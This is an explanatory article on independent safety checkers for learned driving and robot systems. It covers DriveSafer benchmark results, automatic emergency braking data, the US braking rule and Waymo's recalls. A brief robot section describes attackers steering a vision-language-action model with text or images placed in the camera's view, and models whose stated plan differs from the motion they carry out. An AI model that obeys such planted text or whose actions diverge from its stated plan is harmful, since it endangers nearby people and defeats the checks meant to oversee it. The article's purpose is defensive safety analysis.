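Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) extends this to vision-language models. A slow model interprets the scene and advises the planner on what it means, but does not produce a path or a command. A faster system controls the car under formal safety rules. Mobileye aims to use a generative model's knowledge "without placing generative models in the safety loop".

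This division limits the damage a wrong interpretation can do. If the slow model mistakes a closed road for an open one, the car may take a bad route, but the fast system should still brake for a barrier it detects.

Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-developed RSS, also argue in *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) that more data and larger models help, but are too slow a way to reach very low error rates on rare, dangerous scenes. They add in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026) that end-to-end systems often improve much more slowly than classical theory predicts.

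A simple model shows why the rate matters. Suppose the error falls with the amount of data n as

error = c × n^(−α)

where c and α (alpha) are constants. If α is 1, a developer needs ten times as much data to cut errors to a tenth. If α is 0.25, the developer needs 10,000 times as much. A fleet can grow its data tenfold in a few years, but 10,000-fold is another matter. The argument is a good one for rare events, though Mobileye sells the alternative, and developers can also generate rare scenes in simulation instead of waiting to meet them.

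Tesla holds that learning from data is the only practical way to capture the judgements that driving requires. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's claim that the network learns subtle value judgements from real driving. Elluswamy also maintains that engineers can probe the network for its reasoning and its three-dimensional picture of the scene. Such probing is useful for debugging, but as a safety check it has the same weakness as any object list from the driving model, because its results come from the same system that may be wrong.

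The companies' designs are more alike than their slogans suggest. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of Mobileye slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, classes Waymo and Mobileye as compound systems and Tesla as end-to-end, but Waymo trains its model end to end. Wayve promotes a single network, yet its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. A label such as "end-to-end" doesn't show whether something outside the driving model can reject its path, which is what matters for safety.

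### Fewer failures in DriveSafer

Developers can also try to make the model itself safer. DriveSafer does this for DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model that uses camera and lidar data. DiffusionDrive starts from typical paths with random noise added, refines them in two steps, and runs 45 times a second.

Sural and Rajkumar first added three penalties to the training. They penalise a path for leaving the drivable area, for sudden changes in acceleration and for coming too close to another road user. The last of these is

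penalty = max(0, d_min − d)

where d is the distance to the other road user and d_min is the smallest distance allowed without a penalty. If d_min were 2 metres, a path that passed 1.5 metres from a cyclist would incur a penalty of 0.5 at that moment, and one that passed at 3 metres would incur none.

They then added a step that runs while the car is driving:

1. The software takes the model's preferred path and makes variants of it, with changes of 5% in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre.
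2. It adds the model's second and third choices.
3. It scores these alternatives for safety, using a map and the predicted positions of other road users.
4. It outputs the safest one.

DiffusionDrive located other road users only at the current moment, so the researchers had to add a small layer that forecasts their movement. End-to-end designs usually leave out such intermediate results, but without these forecasts the researchers had nothing to score a future path against.

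They tested the result on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded urban driving, with 12,146 scenes. They counted a scene as a catastrophic failure if the planned path led to a collision, left the drivable area or went in a seriously wrong direction. The total fell by 48%:

| Catastrophic failures | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| All others (by subtraction) | 205 | 186 |
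| Total | 653 | 340 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road. The other failures, which include most of the collisions, fell by only about 9%. This makes sense because a map gives the position of the road edge reliably, while estimates of where pedestrians and vehicles are depend on the model's own detections and forecasts. The map helps only if the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane, and Sural and Rajkumar assume that it does.

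The score for progress along the route also rose, from 82.2 to 84.4, so the improvement did not come from driving timidly. But NAVSIM's scenes are short, and other road users follow their recorded movements without reacting to the car. The remaining failure rate of 2.8% of scenes is therefore not a crash rate, and the 48% reduction may be larger or smaller on a real street.

### Why a lower failure rate is not a veto

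DriveSafer chooses the best of the paths it has. If three paths come within 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 metres of a pedestrian, it would choose the third, other things being equal. Unlike DriveSafer, a checker with a veto has a fixed limit and a fallback outside the set of proposed paths. With a 1-metre minimum, it would reject all three and brake.

The scoring step also shares the model's blind spots. If the model misses a pedestrian, every path through that pedestrian gets a good score for avoiding collisions. An outside checker with its own perception might catch the error.

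Training and vetoes can work together, but their benefits overlap. An outside checker with an accurate map might have stopped many of the 448 paths that left the drivable area. Only 154 remain after DriveSafer, so the same checker has fewer failures to prevent. A second source of evidence would help most with the collisions.

A further reason to want both is that a model could halve its total failures and still drive into every overturned lorry. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) argues that a system should fail no more often than human drivers do, but that a good average isn't enough. It argues that the system should also eliminate unreasonable risks, and that its maker should be open about where the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable lies.

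Benchmarks can hide such failures. On another well-known collection of driving scenes, simple networks that received no camera or lidar data came closer to the human driver's path than the best models of the time. Even on NAVSIM, a network that used only the car's own motion scored 93 out of 100 for avoiding collisions. Most driving is easy, so an average over ordinary scenes is a poor measure of performance in the few where a veto matters.

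### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model in a robot has the same structure as an end-to-end driving model, with a written or spoken instruction as an extra input. Some of these models also output their planned steps as text. Developers can check those steps, the resulting motion, or both.

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to clear the table, and the model's stated plan is to pick up a knife, carry it past a seated child and put it in the sink. A checker can turn this plan into a list of actions, objects and places and compare it with written rules, such as one against carrying a blade near a person. It can then reject the plan and request another before the robot moves. But the check depends on correctly identifying the knife and the child. If the checker relies on the same model's description of the scene, any mistake in that description will carry over into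 the check.

A check on motion ignores the plan and limits how the arm moves. The barrier function from the wall example works here too. Let d be the distance between the gripper and the nearest person, and require at least 0.2 metres. If the arm responds quickly to speed commands and the person stands still, the filter can limit the closing speed to

v ≤ α(d − 0.2)

With α at 2 per second, the gripper may approach at 0.6 metres per second from 0.5 metres away and at 0.2 metres per second from 0.3 metres away, and it must stop at 0.2 metres. A moving person requires a larger margin. The filter has no information about what the gripper is holding, so it would allow the robot to pour water onto a power socket if nobody was within reach.

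Checking the stated plan and checking the motion catch different errors, so a good score on one can be misleading. Suppose 600 of 1,000 dangerous actions appear in the stated plan and the other 400 arise only in the motion, perhaps because the arm swings too wide. A plan checker that catches 90% of dangerous plans stops 540 actions, or 54% of the total.

The action a model describes in text may also differ from the one it carries out. This is common in driving models that generate written reasoning, and when the two actions differ, the written one is usually better. A developer could therefore add a check that compares them and pauses the robot if they conflict, for example if the written step is to pick up a sponge but the gripper is heading for a knife. For some models, it may be better to calculate the motion from the written step and discard the motion the model generated.

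Deliberate attacks are another reason not to rely on the stated plan alone. An attacker may steer the model towards a harmful action with misleading instructions, or with text and images placed in view of the robot's camera. The same text may also mislead a language model that checks the plan. Neither a speed limit based on a separate distance sensor nor a factory's light curtain depends on words.

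Whichever check intervenes, the robot needs a fallback that suits what it is doing. If an arm is moving towards someone, freezing is usually safer than continuing. But an arm that freezes while pouring from a kettle keeps pouring, so its fallback has to turn the kettle upright before it stops.

### Can written rules hold back a better driver?

If a learned driver becomes better than the rules that check it, some of the vetoes will make its driving worse. For example, if a van has broken down in a narrow street, a good driver would cross the solid centre line when the road ahead is clear. A checker that strictly enforced the line would keep the car stuck behind the van. Tesla's point about human values applies here, because a programmer cannot list every case where breaking a rule is sensible.

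False vetoes matter more as the driver improves. Suppose a learned driver would crash 1,000 times in a million hours without a checker. The checker prevents 80% of these crashes, but it also makes 20,000 false vetoes, 1% of which cause a crash. It prevents 800 crashes and causes 200, so it makes the system safer overall. If the driver becomes ten times safer and the checker stays the same, the checker prevents 80 crashes and still causes 200, so the system would be safer without it.

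This is a serious objection to leaving an old checker in place indefinitely, but it assumes that false interventions stay constant, and a better driver might trigger fewer. It also assumes that the driver has improved in dangerous cases as well as on average. Sural and Rajkumar report that even the best end-to-end models fail in scenes that a simple rule-based planner handles easily. As long as that is true, the learned driver is better than the rules in some scenes and worse in others, which is when a checker helps most.

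How many good options a checker takes away from a skilled driver also depends on the type of rule it enforces. The rule against crossing a solid line is a convention with sensible exceptions. Stopping distance is limited by physics, and no skill lets a car stop in 20 metres if its tyres need 29. A checker that vetoes only paths from which the car could no longer avoid a collision therefore removes few good options. RSS lies in between, because its 40-metre gap at 20 metres per second includes cautious assumptions about braking that a good driver might reasonably relax in slow, dense traffic.

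A developer could design the checker to veto any path that breaches a physical limit. If a path breaches only a convention, the checker could instead prompt the model to propose another path or give more evidence for the first. Waymo's layer checks both physical limits and traffic laws, and its use of AI may be an attempt to allow for exceptions. However, a checker with that flexibility can also accept a breach that isn't justified.

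Companies can measure much of this before they let a checker veto anything. They can run it silently on a fleet and record each path it would have vetoed and what happened next. If the car drove on safely in 999 of 1,000 cases, most of the vetoes were probably unnecessary, though some of those drives may have been lucky. Simulation can help to separate the unnecessary vetoes from the lucky drives, for instance by replaying each case with a pedestrian who walks slightly faster or a lead car that brakes.

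## What road and fleet records show

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most common separate safety check on the road. The human driver is the doer, and AEB is the checker. It uses its own radar or camera to detect a likely collision ahead, and brakes if the driver has not braked hard enough. Its effect is much easier to measure than that of a check inside a self-driving car, because carmakers sold similar cars with and without it for years.

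### Automatic emergency braking

Researchers seldom know how far each car has travelled, so they usually compare two kinds of crash. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can keep a car from hitting the one ahead, but it does little to keep the car from being hit from behind. Suppose cars without AEB hit the car ahead as often as they are hit from behind. If cars with AEB hit the car ahead only half as often as they are hit from behind, AEB has roughly halved the crashes it was designed to prevent.

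The largest US study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the regulator NHTSA. Its 2025 results drew on about 98 million vehicles. AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It did so even though it can only brake and has no information about where the driver intends to go.

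The benefit for people outside vehicles is smaller. In the same study, the reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others was 9%. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a larger reduction of about 27% in pedestrian crashes. But she found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

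Darkness makes pedestrians harder to detect for the driver and the camera alike, so the check is weakest where the driver most needs it.

An average reduction of about a quarter is also far below the 17 in 20 that Volvo's braking system achieved in the company's idealised simulation of the Tempe crash. Some of the difference is expected because many pedestrians step out too late for any brakes to help.

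Studies that compare cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB) will become harder to do, because new cars without it are disappearing. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 manufacturers in a voluntary agreement now fit AEB to nearly all the vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) that they sell in the US. Researchers will increasingly have to compare newer systems with older ones instead.

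### The US braking rule

The voluntary agreement sets few requirements for how well the brakes must work in difficult conditions. A federal rule, FMVSS 127, is stricter. NHTSA issued it in 2024 and gave major carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Systems must operate at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle ahead. They must also operate at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

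On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and odd at a time when the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars that rely on automatic braking.

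Most new cars will still have some form of AEB during those two years, but the delay postpones the requirement that it work better at high speed and in the dark, where Cicchino found no benefit for pedestrians.

The 2024 rule also tests for false vetoes. At 80 km/h, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches and, in a separate test, between two parked vehicles. It fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of deceleration. Both are sensible tests, because a metal plate reflects radar strongly and parked vehicles stand close to the car's path.

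A system that passes both tests can handle two known causes of false braking, but the tests do not measure how often it brakes for no reason in ordinary traffic, where even one false alarm in a million checks may be too many. NHTSA is now asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests it does not consider the question settled.

### Waymo's crash record

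Waymo's robotaxis provide the largest public record of driving without anyone at the wheel. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's June results, which cover more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026 in five areas. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the same results as estimated numbers of crashes avoided. The last two columns of this table are rough calculations from those figures:

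| Type of crash | Reduction against human drivers | Crashes avoided | Implied number of Waymo crashes | Approximate 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 45 | 3 | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 306 | 67 | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | 155 | 79% to 85% |

If the 45 avoided crashes are 94% of the total expected from human drivers, that total is about 48, so about 3 crashes happened. The ranges account for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for uncertainty in the human figure, so the true ranges are somewhat wider. Chance still cannot plausibly explain reductions this large.

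Chance can easily explain small changes in the first row. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes after 170 million miles, and Rivers mentions a newer company figure of 95%. The June total includes only about three crashes, so one more or one fewer would move the result by about two percentage points.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a paper by Waymo researchers, matches this benchmark to the types of vehicles and roads Waymo uses and the places where it operates. It takes Waymo's crashes from reports the company must file with NHTSA, and the mileage from the company itself. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

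Human drivers don't report every minor crash to the police, so the human injury rate is partly an estimate. Serious crashes are recorded much more reliably, but Waymo has had very few of them, so they provide the least data.

Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. In December 2025, Waymo described its benchmark as one for surface streets, so the results are poor evidence about freeways.

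Waymo's safety margin also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. A benchmark based on all crashes includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right one for judging whether replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis would reduce injuries. The UN regulation sets a harder standard because it requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Waymo's margin over such a driver is probably smaller.

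### Why the record does not measure the check

Crash totals cannot show how much Waymo's onboard validation layer contributes to its low crash rate. Suppose one company's driving model would cause 100 crashes over a given distance, and its checker prevents 90 of them. Another company's model would cause ten over the same distance, and its checker prevents none. Both companies would report ten crashes.

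The AEB studies avoided this problem by comparing cars with and without the check. No robotaxi company publishes results with its checker removed, and none should remove a working safety check from a driverless car on a public road to get them. Companies could publish how often their checkers intervene without putting anyone at risk, but they keep those counts private.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Recalls are a better source for that, because a company has to describe the fault even if nobody was hurt.

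### The school-bus recall

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December for 3,067 vehicles, has the clearest description of a fault. Manufacturers write these reports, so the causes given are Waymo's own account. Its cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, as the law requires, but then drove on while the bus was still displaying the signal.

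The fault came from combining two features that made sense separately. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the path.

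Engineers found the cause in October and finished installing a fix on 17 November. By then, Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault. There had been no collisions, and the company said the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had remained fully functional.

That last point is reassuring about collisions, but it also shows the limits of a collision check. If the lane beside the bus was empty, the check would not have stopped the vehicle. The law makes drivers wait because a child may run out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can detect the child in time.

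NHTSA is now questioning whether the fix worked. On 6 November 2026, it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

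According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA keeps its total count of school bus incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. In its query, NHTSA asks whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the fix could still have cut the rate sharply, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year after that. Suppose there were ten incidents a month before the fix, or 20 in all. If the fix cut the rate by 80%, to two a month, there would still be about 23 more incidents before the query. To judge how much the fix helped, NHTSA needs the rate per mile, or preferably per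 encounter with a stopped bus. But any incident after the fix means that the cars still sometimes pass a stopped bus, whether because of the original fault or another one.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway recalls involve cars that drove where they were not allowed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for the June recall, covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

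Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the second explanation is right, the cars entered a closed lane partly because of a behaviour meant to keep them safe. The school-bus fault was similar, since the software put a reasonable aim, keeping out of a bus's way, ahead of a more important one.

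Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance and gave its cars better information about planned closures.

The problem recurred in the autumn, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed with cones. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's account of the recall documents. The press figure of 3,871 mentioned in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* is the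 number in the June recall filing.

A day later, a Waymo car came up behind police running a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide on 18 November and was still working on a permanent remedy when it announced the recall.

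The 11 incidents behind the November recall involved no collisions or injuries. This is weak reassurance because 11 incidents without a collision are consistent with collisions in as many as 24% of such incidents. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan doubts that the roadblock incident would have ended very badly, since Waymo's cars are good at avoiding obstacles, but points out that police and construction workers may be treating the road as closed.

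At 30 metres per second, a car needs about 79 metres and almost five seconds to stop. A construction worker standing two metres from the lane can walk into it in less than a second and a half, and has little reason to look for traffic in a lane that is supposed to be empty. The car may therefore pass a collision check even though it is already too close to stop if the worker walks into the lane. A checker could allow for this by assuming that anyone in a construction zone might enter the lane, but it would first have to recognise the zone.

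### Hand signals and floods

The other November recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

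Public accounts do not name the component that failed. One plausible explanation is that the software stopped applying the officer's instruction when it could no longer detect the officer. A tracker that deletes a hidden vehicle makes a similar mistake, but an instruction is harder to track because the software has to both remember it and decide when it no longer applies. For example, the car should keep waiting if the officer has stepped behind a lorry, but not if the officer has left for the day.

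Flooded roads caused a different kind of error, in which perception at least partly worked but the response was too weak. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. Water is also hard for an obstacle-based check to handle, because nothing upright stands in the way and a sensor may receive little information about the depth.

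### What a check would have needed

None of the filings describes what Waymo's validation layer did in these incidents. The layer is meant to enforce traffic laws, but it did not keep these cars from moving off beside school buses or entering closed lanes. It may have lacked the information it needed, or had that information and allowed the path anyway. The following distinctions are therefore inferred from the incidents and are not findings about Waymo's software.

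The original school-bus fault looks like the easiest to catch. The cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus, so some part of the software had recognised the signal. A checker could have used that information to enforce a simple rule that a car stopped for a school bus stays there until the lights are off and the stop arm is in. It would not have needed to predict what the bus driver intended, so the August change to the predictions could not have affected it.

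If a bus broke down with its lights still flashing, such a rule would leave the car stuck until a remote operator confirmed that it could move. That delay seems acceptable to protect children, although a company under pressure not to block traffic, as Cruise was, may disagree.

The Phoenix closures are harder for a checker to catch. The cars did not recognise the signs, so a checker that relied on the same description of the scene would have approved the ramp. It would have needed its own way of recognising a closure, or a list of planned closures from the highway authority. The list would be useful because a dirty camera or a badly trained network could not corrupt it, but it would not include a lane that the police had closed five minutes earlier.

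A rolling roadblock is even harder because there may be no sign, cone or map entry to recognise. A rule against overtaking a police car with flashing lights would have caught the November incident, but drivers often have to pass a police car that has stopped on the shoulder. The checker would have to distinguish the two cases by how the police car is moving.

Slowing down early could help in all of these cases. When the car detects several cues that something is unusual, such as cones, flashing lights or a slow police car, it can reduce speed before deciding what they mean. Waymo's June update did this for suspected construction zones. This is a good use of uncertain information, but it was not enough to stop the three cars that entered coned-off lanes in November.

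### Measuring the check itself

Companies could measure how much a safety check contributes without removing it from cars on the road. They already have most of the necessary data.

The simplest step is to publish a log of vetoes that records the rejected path, the reason for the veto, the fallback and what happened next. The log would also need to include the number of miles driven, so that readers can calculate how often vetoes occur. However, if a car brakes and no crash follows, the log alone cannot show whether the braking prevented a crash or was unnecessary.

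Replay can supply much of the missing evidence about what would have happened without a veto. Engineers load the recorded scene into a simulator, switch the checker off and let the main system follow the path the checker vetoed. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 vetoes, and the replays end in 30 collisions. If the vetoes themselves caused five collisions on the road, the checker prevented about 25 on balance. This estimate depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers react.

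Replaying vetoes cannot reveal the dangerous paths that the checker approved. To find those, engineers have to insert faults on purpose, as Bansal and colleagues did when they deleted an obstacle from Apollo's list. Drawing on the Waymo recalls, engineers could also remove a ramp-closure sign from the main system's description of the scene, change its prediction of what a school bus will do, or hide a traffic officer behind a lorry. They would then count how often the checker still stopped the car.

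Tests of a checker should report results separately for each kind of fault. Suppose a checker catches 95% of paths that lead to a collision and 10% of paths that are clear but forbidden. If 900 of 1,000 test faults are of the first kind, its overall score is 86.5%, which hides its weakness on forbidden paths, the kind of fault behind the freeway recalls.

Companies can also learn from software updates. A company that changes only its checker can compare vetoes and incidents before and after, ideally by sending the update to a random half of the fleet first. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it can learn about fairly common faults quickly. The 11 closed-lane incidents happened over about 40 days, or roughly one for every 2 million miles of all its driving. If an update didn't change that rate, there would be only about a 5% chance of driving 6 million miles without an incident,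 a distance the fleet covers in about ten days. Serious crashes are much rarer, at about three in 220 million miles. Waymo would need to drive roughly another 220 million miles without one to be equally confident that an update had reduced them, which would take just over a year at the present pace.

Regulators may be able to get some of this evidence sooner. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a crash in January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. A useful report would establish when the car first detected the child, whether the main system or a separate check ordered any braking, and how much distance was left at that moment. The NTSB published this much detail about Uber's software after the Tempe crash.
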